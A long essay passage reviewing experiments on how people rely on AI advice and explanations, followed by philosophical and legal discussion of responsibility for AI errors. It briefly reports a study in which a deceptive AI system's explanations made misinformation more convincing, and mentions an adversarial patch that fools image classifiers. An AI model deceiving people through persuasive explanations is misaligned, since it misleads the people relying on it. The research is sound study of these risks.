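In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Each participant read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, or saw no figure, but everyone saw the same 40 predictions. Buijsman reports that participants agreed with the model 81% of the time if they had read "95%" and 75% of the time if they had read "60%".

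That is a small gap for such different advisers. If the model had been right in 95% of these cases, someone who agreed with it in 81% of them could have been right in at most 86%, even if they had rejected all its mistakes. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right in 80% of the cases so far. After that, the accuracy figure they had read at the start mattered much less. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, those who had seen the model do well followed it more often, whatever accuracy figure they had read.

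Dell'Acqua (2022) argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better system can even lead to worse decisions. In his model, a person can always find the right answer by making an effort, but she only does so if the risk of following the system seems worse to her than the effort. Suppose she dislikes the effort as much as a 20% risk of being wrong. If the system is right 75% of the time, she does the work herself and is always right. If it is right 85% of the time, she follows it and is wrong 15% of the time.

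He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's maths skills, so he knew the correct answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others got advice from an AI system that they knew was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on the applications than those with the 75% system, and their assessments were less accurate.

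But the drop in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. The difference between the two systems was statistically significant only on a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account. The instructions also described the better system more favorably, so the accuracy figure may not have caused the difference.

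Collins also points out that recruiters who approved every recommendation of the better system would have scored 85%. The actual recruiters got about 26 of every 100 decisions wrong, while the system got only 15 wrong, so at least about 11 of their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice. The recruiters may have been careless, but they did not follow the system's advice often enough for Dell'Acqua's model to explain their scores.

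Buijsman also cites *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment on fake hotel reviews. He reports that participants advised by a system that was 86% accurate kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, and that their score fell from 55.5% without the advice to 53.9% with it. He concludes that they did not benefit because they ignored a system that was much more accurate than they were.

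The original paper doesn't support this. The system was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose the reviews for the experiment so that it was right on half of them. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. The 72% refers only to cases in which the participant was right and the system was wrong, so keeping one's answer was correct. The experiment does show that people could barely tell good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer in 30% of the cases where this corrected a mistake and in 28% of the cases where it created one.

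People can also follow AI too readily. In a 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants, some worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. One task combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in Big Think that consultants without AI solved this task 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those using GPT-4. Buijsman adds that a short training session in using GPT-4 made the results worse, probably because the trained consultants copied its answers more readily.

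In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The combination tended to do best where people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI where the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

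### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An average effect near zero can hide large effects that cancel out, because an explanation might help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. The results of the hotel-review experiment were fairly encouraging. Half of its 199 participants saw the system's advice along with the words in the review that had influenced it most. These participants switched to the system's answer in 39% of the cases where this corrected a mistake and in 31% of the cases where it created one. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3% after they saw the advice, while the group without explanations became slightly less accurate. But the improvement was small, and explanations did not significantly reduce how often people accepted wrong advice.

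Language models write their explanations in fluent prose, which may persuade people more than highlighted words do. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 real clinical cases each and paid them for accuracy. The students estimated how likely each diagnosis was, saw GPT-4's advice, and could then revise their estimates. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

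Since the advice was usually right, the explanations helped on average:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 percentage points

Khanna and colleagues put the net gain at 3.2 points, but that figure doesn't subtract the harm. If neither effect changed in size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any adviser that is right more than about 52% of the time. The result is therefore a weaker case against explanations than the paper's title suggests. Even with higher average accuracy, though, patients would be worse off with the explanations if each diagnosis lost to a misleading explanation did more than 2.6 times as much harm as each diagnosis gained did good.

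The effects were much larger for students who had been unsure of the diagnosis. They gained 13.8 points from explanations of right advice and lost 14.4 from explanations of wrong advice, while confident students hardly changed. Students who saw explanations gave right advice more weight than wrong advice but overrated both, acting as if the system were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong.

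Khanna and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations only when the system's confidence is above a threshold. This would work if the system were usually less confident when it was wrong. It would not help with confident mistakes, which an unsure student is least likely to question.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes an MIT-led study in *Nature Medicine* that compared laypeople with primary care doctors. Laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors looked at images of skin diseases and listed possible diagnoses. Participants saw an AI prediction with either a confidence level or one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or a language model's account of the reasons.

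Laypeople became more accurate with every version, mainly because they recognised harmless moles more often. But they did so largely by deferring to the system. They deferred most to the language model's explanations, whether right or wrong, and found the vague or generic ones more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers after help from a language model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong prediction hurt laypeople more than a right one helped them. Their accuracy improved overall only because the system was seldom wrong.

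The doctors noticed when the system was wrong, and they did best with the prediction alone. Orson Xu, the lead author, explains that a doctor compares the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas a layperson uses it to form an opinion. This fits the results for unsure medical students. However, the comparison between doctors and laypeople is not quite fair because the two groups had different tasks, and a plausible explanation may be more persuasive in a yes-or-no question about a mole than in an open diagnosis. Within the study, the people who did worst without AI also deferred to it most.

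These results are bad news for patients who type their symptoms into a chatbot at home, because they have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the answer. A doctor might need only the recommendation and the system's confidence in it. The researchers also found that people deferred more to the AI when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. They suggest that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing other conditions to consider.

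Other experiments with language models had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. It also describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in some situations, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people who become more cautious also reject more good advice. People in some groups became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or not relying on it when they should have.

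In these studies, nobody intended the wrong advice to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated how far they believed news headlines after an AI system had classified them as true or false. A deceptive system that gave explanations convinced people more than an honest system did and could strengthen their belief in misinformation. Finding an AI's explanation convincing is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good.

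### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people make better decisions only if they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Most explanations don't. If the hospital's system reports that severe narrowing counted for surgery and a weak heart counted against it, the doctor still has to work out whether the narrowing should outweigh the weak heart, which takes about as much effort as deciding without the system.

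In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted in the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

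In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, because people could solve these fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. A second study replaced the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but which people had to follow step by step. People given these directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation.

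The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group is too small to show that people never would, but the result suggests that people don't follow AI blindly when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

In another study, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent. Yin and colleagues had found no effect of a ten-cent bonus in their speed-dating experiment. The difference may be due to the larger payment or to the task. People can solve a maze with more effort, but they can't work out for certain whether two strangers want to meet again. If the task is the reason, higher stakes will make people more careful only when that helps them get closer to the answer.

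When an AI recommends surgery because a scan shows narrowing, a radiologist can check the narrowing on the scan but not the conclusion that it justifies surgery now. An explanation can help with checking the scan, but it may also give the surgeon unjustified confidence in that conclusion.

Language models can make their answers easier to check by citing sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which people relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources, and also when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader who sees a claim about recovery times next to a link to a medical guideline can open the guideline and check the claim. A contradiction can be enough to show that something is wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the answer.

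*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on the AI system used its explanations more often, while people who used the underlying evidence more often said they relied on the AI less. The correlations were fairly weak (0.26 for explanations), and they don't show which came first. Looking at evidence may make people sceptical, or sceptical people may be more likely to look at it.

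Explanations may also help by keeping people alert. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, they kept relying on it as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst. This seems to contradict the finding that explanations increase reliance. The effect may depend on whether people can follow the reasoning, as they can in many puzzles, or must trust it without understanding it, as most laypeople must with skin cancer.

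### Higher trust and better-placed trust

Many studies measure whether explanations increase trust, but more trust is not necessarily better. In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, reports that people's confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

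The study didn't test whether people became better at recognising wrong rulings. Explaining how the AI system works in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the specific recommendation, even though a general explanation contains nothing about the defendant's case. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the effect on trust to people feeling that the court respected them. Courts have good reason to treat people with respect, but they can do so and still rule wrongly. If explanations discourage people from appealing against right and wrong rulings alike, more wrong rulings will stand.

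Trust can also rise without improving decisions, because it can make people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice in both cases. The explanations slightly improved people's decisions but had no effect on trust, which averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think harder, for example by making them wait to see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people then followed wrong advice less often, but also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that let its doctors pick the software they trusted most might therefore choose the version that leads to the most mistakes.

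*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a way to measure separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The paper applies this method to an earlier experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, also on fake hotel reviews. People who saw heatmaps and people who knew the model's accuracy lost about the same amount from misjudging how often to follow it. But those who knew its accuracy, a single number that is easy to provide, were better at choosing the cases than those who saw a heatmap explaining each decision.

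*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that making AI explainable conflicts in principle with making it trusted. Explanations improve a doctor's decisions only if she examines them critically, but if trusting the system means no longer questioning it, she will stop examining them once she trusts it. The paper suggests dividing the two attitudes between different people, so that, for example, the doctor trusts the system and the hospital's safety officer questions it. By studying the explanations, the safety officer could catch patterns of error across many patients, but would probably miss a mistake that affects only one.

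### Giving AI a different role

Buijsman uses such findings to respond to defenders of opaque systems. He argues that even if only results matter, the relevant result is the final decision, which an accurate system may not improve. He adds that without reasons it is harder to challenge a decision or prevent the same mistake from happening again.

Buijsman expects better explanations to help people decide when to follow AI advice, although he knows that explanations have done poorly in experiments. In several of these experiments, people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. Buijsman infers that the explanations had not given them any understanding, so the results are little evidence of what real understanding would achieve. This inference is fair, but it leaves his expectation mostly untested. The clearest support for that expectation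 comes from tasks like the mazes, in which people learned whether the answer was right without learning anything about how the system had found it.

His proposal to give AI roles in which people can still explain the decision doesn't depend on that hope. He gives three examples:

- **Sepsis:** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it by the test results.
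- **Breast cancer screening:** In a Swedish trial published in 2023, one radiologist and one AI system examined each woman's images independently, instead of two radiologists. Either could send her for further tests, on which the diagnosis then depended. This saved work and found more cancers.
- **Insurance claims:** A system pays out claims that score highly enough. All other claims go to an employee, who assesses them without AI and can give reasons for any refusal.

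In the last two examples nobody has to decide whether to follow the AI, so neither kind of error in the table can arise. Explanations also matter less, because there is no advice for them to make more persuasive. But an opaque system can still influence a decision that a person can fully explain. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed the patient's illness, the doctor may give a clear and honest explanation for the wrong diagnosis.

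A more serious objection is that Buijsman's evidence can equally support removing the person from the decision. If people make poor use of accurate advice, a hospital could get better results by letting the system decide. Collins draws this conclusion about the recruiters, who scored 74.4% using a system that would have scored 85% alone. Suppose the hospital's system were right about surgery in 90 of 100 cases, and surgeons who used it only to mark places on the scan were right in 84. Under Buijsman's proposal, all 100 patients would have a surgeon who could explain the decision, but six more decisions would be wrong.

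Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system gets better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of results. He doubts this will happen often when people have to accept or reject the system's output, but the objection is about cases in which they don't have to. In those cases, he would have to rely on his other reasons for wanting explanations, such as people's control over their own lives, and say how many wrong operations those reasons justify.

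Dell'Acqua could say that the system was 85% accurate because he had the correct answer for every application, but a hospital seldom knows what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. The *Nature Medicine* study found that people did much better than AI on images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features, and a system can score well overall and still fail in such unusual cases. A hospital could send these cases to a surgeon and let the system decide the rest, but only if it could recognise them beforehand.

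The insurer can avoid this problem because its system only approves claims, and a wrong approval costs the company money without hurting the claimant. The hospital can't divide decisions about back surgery in the same way, because an unnecessary operation and a missed one both harm the patient.

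## Who answers for it when AI advice is wrong?

Some patients will get bad advice no matter how a hospital divides the work between surgeons and AI. Suppose the patient with the narrowed spine has the operation on the system's recommendation, can barely walk afterwards, and later learns that the recommendation was a mistake. She will want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean several things.

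People are causally responsible if what they did helped to bring about the harm. They are blameworthy if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. They are answerable if the patient is entitled to hear from them what they did and why, and they are liable if the law makes them pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed such senses of responsibility in 1968, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies a revised version of his list to AI.

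The system in the operation case helped to cause the harm, since the patient would not have had the operation without its recommendation. But it has no money to compensate her, and *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a paper on AI in gastroenterology, argues that an algorithm cannot take responsibility for a clinical decision because it has neither moral agency nor intentions. People and organisations therefore have to accept the blame, explain what happened and pay compensation, and which of them should do so depends on what went wrong.

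| What went wrong | Who is to blame | Who should answer to the patient | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician uploaded another patient's scan | The technician | The technician and the hospital | Usually the hospital |
| The company hid the system's frequent errors with weak hearts | The people who hid them | The company | Usually the company |
| The system misjudged an unusual spine, which nobody could have foreseen | Nobody | Perhaps the surgeon, the hospital and the company | Depends on the law |

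Most of the philosophical debate is about cases like the one in the last row.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such cases would become common. People are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so anyone who uses the machine as described has control over it and takes on the responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

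Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift whose software adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

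Matthias also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A false alarm can cause a healthy person great distress, but it is less dangerous than a missed cancer. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the developers meant the system for places without experts. Matthias points out that if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine.

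Matthias's argument is strongest for a single mistake. A company whose system is wrong in 5% of cases cannot foresee that it will be wrong about a particular patient, but can foresee about 50 errors in the next 1,000 cases. Someone at the company decided the system was good enough to sell, and someone at the hospital decided to buy it. Both can be asked to defend those decisions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

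### Is there really a gap?

Some critics accept that nobody may be to blame for an AI system's mistake but deny that this is new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society can accept AI on the same terms, as long as developers make the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is unclear whether anyone can set such standards for systems whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users.

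AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* uses lifts to argue the opposite of Matthias. About a hundred years ago, lifts had human operators. When they became automatic, liability for accidents passed to the manufacturer for faulty design, to the building's owner for poor maintenance, or to the passenger for misuse, and nobody complained of a gap in responsibility. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, so their makers could foresee what they would do. The example therefore doesn't answer Matthias, but it shows that people can reassign responsibility when a machine replaces a worker.

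Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a technology-based gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. This is plausible for answering and paying, which people can reassign by agreement. It is less plausible for blame, because no agreement can make a careful engineer guilty of carelessness. How much that matters depends on how important reactions such as resentment are to responsibility, an older question that Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, find underlying the debate. If such reactions are central to responsibility, the patient loses something when there is nobody she can fairly resent, even if she is compensated.

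Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task keep the responsibility for it. In his view, doctors who let software draw lots for scarce hospital resources are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reply that these doctors have already decided to distribute the resources by lot and leave only the draw to the software. They describe a harder case where a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a system classifies it as benign. The system is more accurate than he is and has been right in earlier disagreements, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The patient dies of cancer.

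Suppose the system is right about 95 of 100 tumours and the radiologist about 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23 tumours. The system will be right about 19 of these (0.95 × 0.20 × 100) and the radiologist about 4 (0.05 × 0.80 × 100). By always deferring to the system, he would give up four correct diagnoses but avoid 19 wrong ones. If this patient was one of the four, it seems unfair to blame him for following the better policy.

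He could, however, have recommended a biopsy whenever either he or the system suspected malignancy, because a biopsy does much less harm than a missed cancer. The spine surgeon has no equally safe option when she and the system disagree.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that there is a problem but think it is really four problems:

- Nobody may be to blame for a harm, as Matthias argued. They add that large organisations produced such cases long before AI, because so many people contribute to each outcome.
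- A doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis may be unable to explain it to her patient.
- Public authorities may become less accountable when decisions pass from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not say why their software had made mistakes about welfare benefits.
- Engineers and managers may not see it as their job to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it.

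No single remedy covers all four. Better explanations could help the doctor, but they would not make a contractor open its files. A court could order the contractor to open them, but that would not make managers care about harm before it happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing technology and institutions together for "meaningful human control". According to Lang and colleagues, this approach requires a system's behaviour to fit human interests and to be traceable to someone who understands how the system works and what is morally at stake. Nobody can fill that role for an opaque system if it requires understanding why the system gave a particular recommendation. The hospital's safety officer could fill it if it only requires knowing how reliable the system is and where it tends to fail.

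In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener admits that most philosophers would not call the driver morally responsible, and one could say that he owes the parents compassion rather than an answer. But they would surely be right to expect him to tell them what happened and whether he had been careful.

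Answering in Kiener's sense does not require a detailed explanation. The driver can say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control, and sometimes an apology is enough. The surgeon could tell the patient what she had checked and why she had relied on the system, even if nobody knew why its advice was wrong. The engineers, testers and regulators who contributed to the harm would have to answer too. Each would have to answer for the whole harm, because one person's responsibility does not decrease when others are also responsible.

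Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe how using AI in clinical decisions leaves several people who might be responsible. In practice, having more people to hold responsible may do little for the patient. If thirty people each owe her an answer, but each knows only a small part of what happened, she may spend months being passed from one to the next.

Lang and colleagues want the people involved to voluntarily take responsibility for harm that is not strictly their fault. Hospitals and their staff would explain decisions to patients and answer for past harm. Developers would anticipate errors and prevent them from happening again. Lang and colleagues argue that refusing would be wrong, though not blameworthy, because everyone involved chose to build or use the system knowing that they could not fully understand its mistakes.

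But a hospital that takes responsibility for explaining an opaque recommendation still cannot explain it. It can apologise, pay for further treatment and change its procedures. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that sent home a 12-year-old boy in 2012, shortly before he died of sepsis. The hospital then required additional checks before discharging patients, partly as an obligation to his family. A hospital could respond similarly to an AI error it does not understand, for example by sending every patient with a similarly unusual spine to a second surgeon.

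### Blaming the nearest person

When nobody has agreed on such an arrangement, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled, and this protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

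One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had misread the situation.

People in this position are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone instead of the road. Investigators also criticised the company's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some blame, but people are bad at the tedious job the company had given her, which was to watch a car that usually drove itself.

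Doctors could easily end up in the same position. In interviews for *Bridging perspectives*, most AI experts and most health professionals said that the professionals hold final responsibility for clinical decisions. One patient interviewed for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* said that responsibility stays with "the one who is holding the knife". *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* warns that clinicians will probably bear an unjust burden unless they and developers agree on how to share responsibility before anyone uses the system.

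It is fair to blame a doctor only for errors she had the time, information and authority to catch. In the earlier example, a doctor accepted 12 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations. To blame her for one of the 12, the hospital would have to show that a careful doctor would have noticed the error, because her signature alone doesn't prove that. If the hospital had given her only two minutes for each case, or had criticised her for rejecting the system's advice too often, it should take much of the blame.

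### Can people vouch for results they do not understand?

When the surgeon passes on the system's advice, the patient may think the surgeon is vouching for it. The philosophers Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters disagree about whether anyone can vouch for the output of an opaque system. Their dispute is about science, where researchers constantly depend on work they cannot check themselves.

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that researchers have to trust their colleagues, not merely rely on them. They trust them not to cheat or steal ideas, and to make acceptable decisions about values, such as which risks of error to run. This trust can extend to scientific instruments as long as somebody understands the instruments and answers for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it. But nobody fully understands an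 opaque neural network, so Koskinen concludes that nobody can take informed responsibility for its results.

To show what can go wrong, she describes a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label any scene as a toaster. Scientists would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake, and nobody could tell them where to look for one.

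Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much by assuming that taking responsibility for a tool requires fully understanding its internal workings. Peters thinks it is enough if people can design, monitor and control the tool so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents, for example, take responsibility for what their three-year-old does without understanding the processes in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters also fears that Koskinen's view gives AI developers an excuse when their products fail.

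The example of the child does not settle the question, because parents who pay for a broken window are not vouching for the child's story about how it broke. In a reply that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen similarly says that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool even if they cannot take informed responsibility for what it produces. Her view doesn't excuse them from blame or from paying compensation, but Peters insists that they must also answer for the results, since they choose the training data and the tests.

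Koskinen has a better answer to the point about scientists' minds. A researcher may get an idea in a dream, but she has to support it with reasons that others can examine, and those reasons need not resemble the way she arrived at it. Koskinen therefore objects to opaque AI when its output serves as the evidence, but not when it suggests hypotheses for people to test by other means.

Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to protein deposits in the scan, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Software that explains AI outputs can offer similar evidence by highlighting a region of the scan and giving details of the system's training and accuracy. Developers can also hide that region and test whether the system performs worse. Some uncertainty remains, as it does with people, and Peters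 suggests that trust and responsibility can come in degrees.

This comparison works if another specialist can look at the highlighted region and recognise the deposits. But then she has confirmed the diagnosis herself, and Koskinen has no reason to object. If she sees nothing unusual there, she can rely only on the system's training and accuracy, which can support only some claims.

Suppose researchers want to know how many of 1,000 scans show a tumour. Earlier tests found that their system flags 90% of scans with a tumour and, by mistake, 10% of scans without one. It flags 260 of the 1,000 scans. If x is the number of scans with a tumour, then

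0.9x + 0.1(1,000 − x) = 260, so x = 200.

The researchers can vouch for this estimate without understanding any of the outputs, as long as the error rates from the tests also hold for the new scans. About 180 of the 260 flagged scans show a tumour and about 80 do not, but the researchers cannot say which are which, so they cannot vouch for any particular result.

This supports Peters on many uses of AI in science and Koskinen on individual results. The surgeon can vouch for how the hospital tested its system and how often the advice has been right with similar patients. But if she tells this patient that the operation is the right choice, the patient will expect the surgeon to have reasons of her own.

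### Who has to pay?

Matthias now thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times (2023). Courts can already make companies pay for bad AI advice without finding a particular person to blame.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its rules did not allow applications after the journey. The airline in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the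 chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer or which employee should have prevented it. But the case was unusually simple, because Air Canada's own rules showed the answer was wrong and Moffatt could calculate what it had cost him. The patient would find it much harder to prove that the advice to operate was wrong, or how she would have fared without the operation.

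The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of this easier to prove. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it was not careless. An injured person with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

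This would help the patient if the system had failed in a way it should not have. But one wrong recommendation does not make a product defective. If the company had advertised the system as right in 95% of cases, and it was, the patient might be one of the other 5%. The directive also lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence. An error that nobody could have foreseen may therefore leave the patient with no compensation and nobody to blame.

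The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, and it may not cover every kind of advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether advice from a general chatbot is closer to that column or to the output of medical software.

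Insurance can ensure there is money to pay an injured person. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions, and the company has said that its malpractice insurance covers the system and holds it to the standard of a doctor. This helps patients because a young company might otherwise go bankrupt after a few large claims. The doctor's standard also lets courts ask a familiar question, whether a competent doctor would have renewed the prescription, and they can answer it without understanding the system. But liability insurance normally pays only if the company is liable or agrees to settle, so a patient may still have to prove her case. In the state's acne pilot, a doctor approves only the first 100 prescriptions in advance. No doctor will have made the decision for later patients, which protects doctors from being blamed for errors they had little control over but leaves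 patients with only the company to turn to.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft would most clearly help someone whose data an AI agent destroyed while working for somebody else. It is less clear that it would help people who get bad advice. A patient who asks a chatbot about her back is its user and perhaps not a third party, and a court might not regard advice as an action against her.

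People harmed by a mistake often want an apology or an admission of fault as well as money, and none of these rules requires either. Companies often settle claims without admitting fault. Lang and colleagues want clinicians to be able to say "it was my fault" even when the fault is uncertain. They acknowledge that this might invite lawsuits, but expect accurate AI to reduce errors and therefore the overall risk of being sued. Even so, a surgeon's apology could still be used as evidence against her.

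Legislators can remove this obstacle. In British Columbia, courts cannot treat an apology as proof of fault, even if it includes an admission. Many US states protect only expressions of sympathy, so a surgeon there can safely say she is sorry about the patient's pain but not that she should have questioned the system's advice. But an admission doesn't guarantee compensation. A year before the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

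## What explanation is owed to the person a decision affects?

A woman whose bank turns down her loan application may deserve to know why, even though she usually has no claim to compensation or an apology. Those are for people whom a decision has harmed, and the bank may have made no mistake.

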